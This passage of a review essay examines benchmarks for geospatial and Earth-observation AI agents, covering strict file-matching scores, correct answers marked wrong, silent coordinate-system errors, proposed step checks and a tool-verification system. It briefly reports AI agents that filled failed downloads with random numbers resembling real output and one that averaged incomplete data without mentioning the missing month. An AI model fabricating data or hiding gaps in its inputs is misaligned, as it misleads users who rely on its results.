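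### Did earlier benchmarks lack reference outputs?

Pothuri and colleagues claim that no existing benchmark for GIS agents provides ground-truth outputs, and that benchmark designers therefore had to score agents by comparing code or trajectories, or by using a model as judge. They name GeoAnalystBench, GeoBenchX and GeoAgentBench as the closest earlier works.

The claim is fair for GeoBenchX, whose judges compare solutions and never check the final number, but it is wrong for GeoAgentBench. Yu and colleagues ran their reference solutions and required the outputs to match the original results, including the shapes and values in the data. So the reference outputs exist, but the scoring uses only a picture of the final map.

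GeoAnalystBench came with solutions by experts but scored agents by how similar their code was. *GISclaw* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in March and has since been revised, goes further. Han and colleagues rewrote all 50 expert solutions with free software and used a program to compare the agents' data files with the reference files. For raster files, which are grids of pixels, the score is

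0.2 × same dimensions + 0.2 × same CRS + 0.3 × correlation score + 0.3 × relative-error score.

The program checks other kinds of file less strictly. For vector files, which hold points, lines or polygons, it compares the number of objects, the CRS and the column names, but not the shapes. A file with the right number of flood zones, all in the wrong places, could get full marks. For tables, it uses the correlation between columns, which stays at 1 even if every area is too large by the same factor.

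Even by these lenient checks, agents can finish a task without getting it right. In Han and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 had a 100% success rate, which apparently means it completed every task, but its average output accuracy was only 0.56. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed slightly fewer tasks but was more accurate, at 0.64. The prompts included the human experts' workflow, so the agents didn't have to plan from scratch.

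The idea is older still outside GIS files. In 2024, GeoLLM-QA and GeoLLM-Engine compared the final state of a platform, and in 2025, Earth-Bench and the Cloud-Based Geospatial Benchmark had reference answers. GISAgentBench's new contribution seems to be strict scoring of complete files, including their values and shapes, on several hundred tasks.

Such claims of novelty are common in this field. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (October 2026), a benchmark for environmental analysis, argues that the few public benchmarks for geospatial agents cover general GIS tasks, not environmental science. TerraBench, which covers air quality, water and farming, came out four months earlier.

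### Correct answers marked wrong

One GISAgentBench task is to find a point inside each neighbourhood of the San Francisco Bay Area. Any point inside the boundary should be correct, but the scoring program accepted only the reference answer. The reference solution converts the neighbourhoods to another coordinate reference system and then picks the points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the points first and then converted them. Its points were inside the right neighbourhoods but in different positions from the reference points, so it failed the task with a closeness of zero.

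In another task, an agent has to outline the areas near Denver where the slope is at least 20%, using a grid of 10-metre cells. The file name of the elevation data suggests a grid of about 81 metres, so the agent has to estimate the heights in between. The standard methods for this give slightly different slopes, and the printed task doesn't specify which to use. Where the slope is close to 20%, a tiny difference can change which cells are included, and so the outline. All six models failed. Some may have made real mistakes, but an expert who chose another method would probably have failed too.

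Rounding can cause the same problem. Many of the tasks require values with two decimal places. If the reference calculation gives 3.1449 and the agent calculates 3.1451, the files will contain 3.14 and 3.15. The rounded values differ by 0.3%, about thirty times the tolerance, although the unrounded values were within it.

It is hard to know how many acceptable answers were marked as failures. In 14% of the 1,381 labelled failures, the agent carried out every required operation in a valid order and the notes give no reason for the wrong output. Another 14% came from tasks that no model solved. If all of these runs were acceptable, the average success rate would rise from 24% to about 42%. The true figure is probably much lower. However, other categories may also include acceptable answers, since the interior points could easily count as an error of order.

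With strict matching, anyone who scores the same files gets the same result, and no judge model is needed. Most of its unfairness could be fixed without losing these advantages. A program can check whether a point is inside a polygon, and the task can specify how to estimate missing heights. Tolerances could also vary with the task, as they do in TerraBench. A legal boundary may need to be accurate to the centimetre, but an average vegetation index doesn't need four correct digits to be useful.

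### Which pitfalls predicted failure

Before testing any models, GIS experts tagged each GISAgentBench task with common pitfalls for human analysts. A task can have several tags. The last column below is calculated from the overall average of 23.8%.

| Pitfall | Tasks | Solved with this tag | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or overlapping shapes | 113 | 15.2% | About 28% |
| Mismatched CRSs | 244 | 22.0% | About 28% |
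| Pixels with no data | 90 | 24.1% | About 24% |
| Unclear boundary rules, such as whether touching counts as inside | 180 | About 27% | About 20% |
| Mismatched units | 47 | About 27% | About 23% |

Pothuri and colleagues conclude that the tags predict failure, but only two of the five do. Agents succeeded on tasks with broken shapes little more than half as often as on other tasks. The difference was smaller for CRS mismatches. Missing pixels made no difference, and agents did slightly better on tasks with unclear boundaries or mismatched units, perhaps because those tasks were easier in other ways. The tasks with broken shapes may likewise have been harder in other ways, so the table doesn't prove that the shapes caused the failures.

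The notes on failed runs give a missing CRS conversion as the cause in only 2.8% of cases, even though 70% of the tasks have the CRS tag. The notes are based largely on the names of the tools an agent called, so they could easily miss a conversion to the wrong CRS.

The experts' tags didn't cover every trap either. One untagged task was to convert a land-cover image of the Netherlands into polygons in the Dutch national CRS, which uses metres. All six models failed it. Claude Opus 4.6 made a single tool call, which ran without an error, and submitted polygons with coordinates in degrees.

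## Geospatial errors hidden by a plausible answer, 2026

Claude Opus 4.6's error on the Dutch land-cover task was detectable because GISAgentBench had a correct file to compare with its polygons. People who use agents for real work usually have no such file, and a tool call that runs without an error can look the same whether its result is right or wrong. In April 2026, Munir and colleagues argued that silent errors like this are built into EO work, and that this breaks several assumptions behind general agents and the tests for them.

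In programming, it is often reasonable to assume that an agent will find out about a mistake soon after making it and can undo it. A failed test points to a recent edit, and the agent can restore the old file. But if an agent averages 10-metre pixels into 60-metre ones, a channel 10 metres wide may disappear while later tools still run normally.

The argument about undoing changes is a little overstated, since an environment can keep the original files. Silent errors are harder to fix, because a backup only helps an agent that suspects a problem. In one case Han and colleagues describe, a loading tool returned a single grid of pixels instead of a stack of spectral bands. When the agent asked for a band, it got a row of pixels and no error message. GPT-5.4 spent 35 rounds trying to explain the strange values without finding the cause, but needed three rounds after the researchers fixed the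 tool.

### Four mistakes in one flood map

Munir and colleagues give the example of an agent that estimates the area of a flood from images taken before and after it. The agent makes four mistakes and still reports a plausible area. Suppose the correct result is 40,000 flooded pixels of 10 by 10 metres, or 4.0 square kilometres.

The first mistake is using images from the wrong dates. If the "before" image comes from the dry season, the agent may count a river's normal seasonal water as flooding. *RSure-Agent* documents a case from a task about yearly temperatures in the Ganges Delta from 2015 to 2020. Earth-Agent used only the image from 1 January of each year and found a rise of 0.58 °C per year. An agent that averaged all 161 images found a fall of 1.45 °C per year, though neither trend was statistically significant.

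The agent also performs operations in the wrong order, such as comparing the two images before aligning them. If one image is one pixel out of place, a straight riverbank 10 kilometres long can produce a strip of 1,000 pixels wrongly marked as flooded, or 0.1 square kilometres. Pothuri and colleagues report that the most common ordering mistake in GISAgentBench was computing slope from elevation data before changing the pixel size.

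The other two mistakes are mismatched CRSs and a wrong unit conversion. Dividing 4,000,000 square metres by 1,000 instead of 1,000,000 gives 4,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Luxembourg. A user would probably notice that, but might not notice an error caused by mismatched CRSs.

### How 4.0 square kilometres becomes 9.7

Most online maps use a CRS called Web Mercator. Its coordinates are nominally in metres, but the map stretches distances more and more towards the poles. At latitude φ, it multiplies lengths by about 1/cos φ and areas by about 1/cos² φ. At 50 degrees, cos φ is 0.643, so the flood's apparent area is

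4.0 / 0.643² ≈ 9.7 square kilometres.

An agent can make this mistake by taking the flood's outline from a web map and computing the area directly from the coordinates, or by converting the image to Web Mercator with 10-metre pixels and counting the flooded ones. The second method gives about 96,800 pixels instead of 40,000, or 9.7 square kilometres instead of 4.0. Both are believable sizes for a flood, and the unit looks right. The same procedure would give the correct area at the equator.

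Whether a benchmark would catch the error depends on what it checks:

| What the benchmark checks | Would it catch the error? |
|---|---|
| Names of the tools | Only if the reference has a separate CRS conversion that the agent left out |
| Arguments of each call | Probably, if the CRS is one of them |
| A picture of the finished map | Probably not, since the flood's shape hardly changes |
| A yes-or-no answer, such as whether the flood covered more than 3 square kilometres | No |
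| A number within 5% of the reference | Yes |
| A complete output file | Yes, if it includes the area |

TerraBench and GISAgentBench would therefore be better at catching this mistake than a comparison of tool names or a judge that looks at the map. But even a numerical check can miss it if the question is what share of a district flooded. Web Mercator enlarges the flood and the district by almost the same factor, so the percentage comes out right. The agent could use the same method to compare flood areas in Norway and Spain and get a badly wrong answer.

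Smaller errors can also pass a numerical check. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's experiment in which an agent analysed the water balance of large river basins. The agent failed to weight each grid cell by the share of it that was land, although its script had located the variable with the cell areas. Its values were still within a few percent of the reference, so a check with a 5% tolerance might have accepted them. When agents had to use a set of validated tools instead, the share of tasks they solved on the first attempt rose from about 5% to 82%. The experiment had only seven tasks, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

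### Checking the steps

To catch such errors directly, a benchmark would have to check the data between steps. Munir and colleagues propose that an agent's environment keep a record of the current data, including their coordinate reference system, pixel size, area covered, dates, sensor, uncertainty and origin. Before each tool call, a program would compare the record with the tool's requirements and reject invalid calls. After the call, it would check the result, including its units and whether the values are physically possible.

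For the flood example, the rules might look like this:

| Mistake | What the record needs | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates | Date of each image | The images must come from set periods before and during the flood |
| Wrong order | Position and size of the pixels | Compare two images only if their pixels line up |
| Mismatched layers | CRS of each layer | Combine layers only if they use the same CRS |
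| Area measured in Web Mercator | CRS of the flood outline | Don't compute areas from coordinates that distort them |
| Wrong unit | Unit of each number | Check every conversion against the recorded unit |

Limits on plausible values are weaker than these rules. They could flag 4,000 square kilometres for a small river, but not 9.7.

Munir and colleagues also suggest scores for whole trajectories. "Pipeline integrity" is the share of steps that pass the checks. Another score, the discounted inconsistency burden, gives more weight to early errors:

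DIB = Σₜ βᵗℓₜ / Σₜ βᵗ,

where ℓₜ is the inconsistency found at step *t*, counting from zero, and β is at most 1.

An analysis can do well on both scores even when one error ruins its answer. Suppose an agent measures the flood in five steps and makes only one mistake, computing the area in Web Mercator in the last step. Its pipeline integrity is 4/5, or 80%. With β = 0.5 and ℓ = 1 for the bad step, the burden is 0.0625/1.9375, or about 3%. Loading the wrong image in the first step would give a burden of 52%, even if it changed the area much less. These scores could help a developer compare agents, but a user would benefit more from a warning whenever an invalid step affects the answer.

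Kuznetsov and colleagues propose similar checks for agents that write code. A program would reject some mistakes before the code runs, such as averaging a latitude-longitude grid without allowing for its smaller cells near the poles. Other checks would run alongside the code, for instance to confirm that changing the grid hasn't changed the total amount of rain. The researchers note that existing checkers mostly inspect data files, whereas these errors arise in the code an agent writes on the spot.

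Some of their proposals come from problems with their own agents. When a download failed, agents sometimes filled the gap with random numbers that looked like model output. Another agent took a climate model's future projection, subtracted a historical dataset based on observations, and called the difference climate change. The difference also included the model's bias, and only a later review caught the mistake.

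A full record also helps reviewers. In an experiment that Kuznetsov and colleagues cite, a language model looked for flaws that researchers had planted in AI-run studies. It was right 55% of the time with only the paper and 82% of the time with the code and logs as well.

### Does checking the steps force one method?

Munir and colleagues want future benchmarks to include intermediate steps that experts have verified. That would take a lot of work, since ThinkGeo and TerraBench each took hundreds of hours to build even without experts confirming the state of the data after every step. Scoring agents against a verified trajectory can also penalise valid alternatives, as it does with Earth-Bench's reference trajectories.

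However, rules about validity don't have to prescribe one method. An agent could measure the flood by counting pixels in UTM, by converting its outline to a CRS that preserves area, or by calculating the area on the Earth's curved surface. All three would pass the rules above, and only the Web Mercator measurement would fail. Munir and colleagues allow for this by separating whether a step is permissible from how good it is. Rules also take less work than trajectories, because the same rule about areas can apply to hundreds of tasks.

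This answers most of the objection, but rules can still be too strict. An agent might measure 9.7 square kilometres in Web Mercator, then multiply by cos² 50° to get the right area, and a simple rule would stop it at the first step. A general rule also can't determine when a particular flood peaked, so an expert would still have to set the acceptable dates for each task, though that is much less work than writing the whole solution.

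### Agents that trust faulty tools

An agent can follow all of these rules and still give a wrong answer about the flood if its water detector labels shadows as water. EO-Gym's verified and unverified modes partly separate such tool errors from planning errors. *RSure-Agent*, published in October 2026, measures how often agents pass on tool errors.

The team examined 1,229 trajectories from existing agents on Earth-Bench, ThinkGeo and TerraLogic, a benchmark with long chains of geospatial reasoning. They counted a tool output as wrong if it disagreed with the reference even though the tool had run normally. These are the task counts implied by their percentages:

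| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Agent relied on a tool output | At least one such output was wrong | The error reached the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-Bench, GPT-5 | 248 | 220 | 50 | 41 |
| ThinkGeo, GPT-4o | 436 | 400 | 165 | 151 |
| TerraLogic, GPT-4o | 545 | 480 | 191 | 178 |

In total, a faulty output led to a wrong answer in 370 tasks, or 30%. On Earth-Bench, these cases account for roughly half of the agent's failures.

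RSure-Agent requires each tool to return its result with evidence, such as the detector's settings, the outlines of the objects it found, and the number of valid pixels. A program first checks that the evidence is complete and that the agent isn't repeating a call. Then a second copy of the agent's language model, which has no access to the earlier reasoning, compares the result with the image and the evidence. This second copy can accept the result, reject it, or ask for more evidence.

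In one task, the agent had to measure the area of some small vehicles. The tool returned 506.6 square metres because its outline included a swimming pool. The checker detected the pool and requested a better outline, which gave 34.2 square metres, within the accepted range.

The checker also receives a score for how well the tool has done on similar tasks. If the tool has made *n* earlier calls on that type of task, and *v* of them ran properly in tasks with a correct final answer, the score is

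(*v* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With 8 such calls out of 10, the score is 9/12, or 0.75. The object-detection tool scored 0.93 on counting tasks, while the change-detection tool scored 0.32 on change-detection tasks. The scores are rough because a call that worked still counts against the tool if the agent later made an unrelated mistake.

With GPT-5 as the model, the team compared the full system with a version that had the same tools and call limit but no checks or reliability scores:

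| Benchmark | Wrong outputs that reached the answer, without checks | With checks | Right answers, without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-Bench | 95.5% | 69.6% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| ThinkGeo | 93.4% | 71.2% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| TerraLogic | 96.8% | 75.5% | 26.4% | 31.4% |

The first two columns are shares of the tasks with a wrong output, and those tasks differ between the two versions, so the gains in right answers are better evidence. Those gains are small, and the one on Earth-Bench is eight tasks, which could be chance, though accuracy rose on all three benchmarks. The checks increased token use by 19% and average running time by 4% on Earth-Bench.

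Even with checks, most wrong outputs led to wrong answers. The checker may miss the same errors as the agent, since both use the same model. The agent may also misuse a good result after the checker accepts it. In 520 tasks, the checker requested more evidence and later accepted a result, but only 47% of the final answers were right.

One Earth-Bench question asks for the average land temperature in the Sahara from June to September 2018, but the folder has no images from September. Earth-Agent averaged the seven available images and chose the closest answer option without comment. RSure-Agent noticed the gap before its first tool call and tried another method, which also lacked the necessary data. It then chose the same option, as the benchmark's rules required, and both agents were wrong. The answer score gives RSure-Agent no credit for noticing the missing month, which a user would want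 to know about.

*Five takeaways from the Agentic AI for Earth Observation workshop* (November 2026), from the European Space Agency's Φ-lab, lists knowing when to stop a task entirely among the abilities an agent needs. It followed an October workshop in Berlin that drew more than 500 people. It also calls for human oversight and "rigorous scientific evaluation" where needed, and for scrutiny of the whole workflow, from the original data to the result. Munir and colleagues want something similar, but the agreement isn't entirely independent, because their co-author Begüm Demir is deputy director of the Berlin institute that organised the workshop with the lab.

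ESA Φ-lab also warns that more agents and tool calls don't necessarily produce better results. Results on Earth-Bench are consistent with this. With GPT-5, RSure-Agent made 1.8 tool calls for every one in the reference solution, including its extra calls for checking, while Earth-Agent made 2.4 and got slightly fewer answers right.
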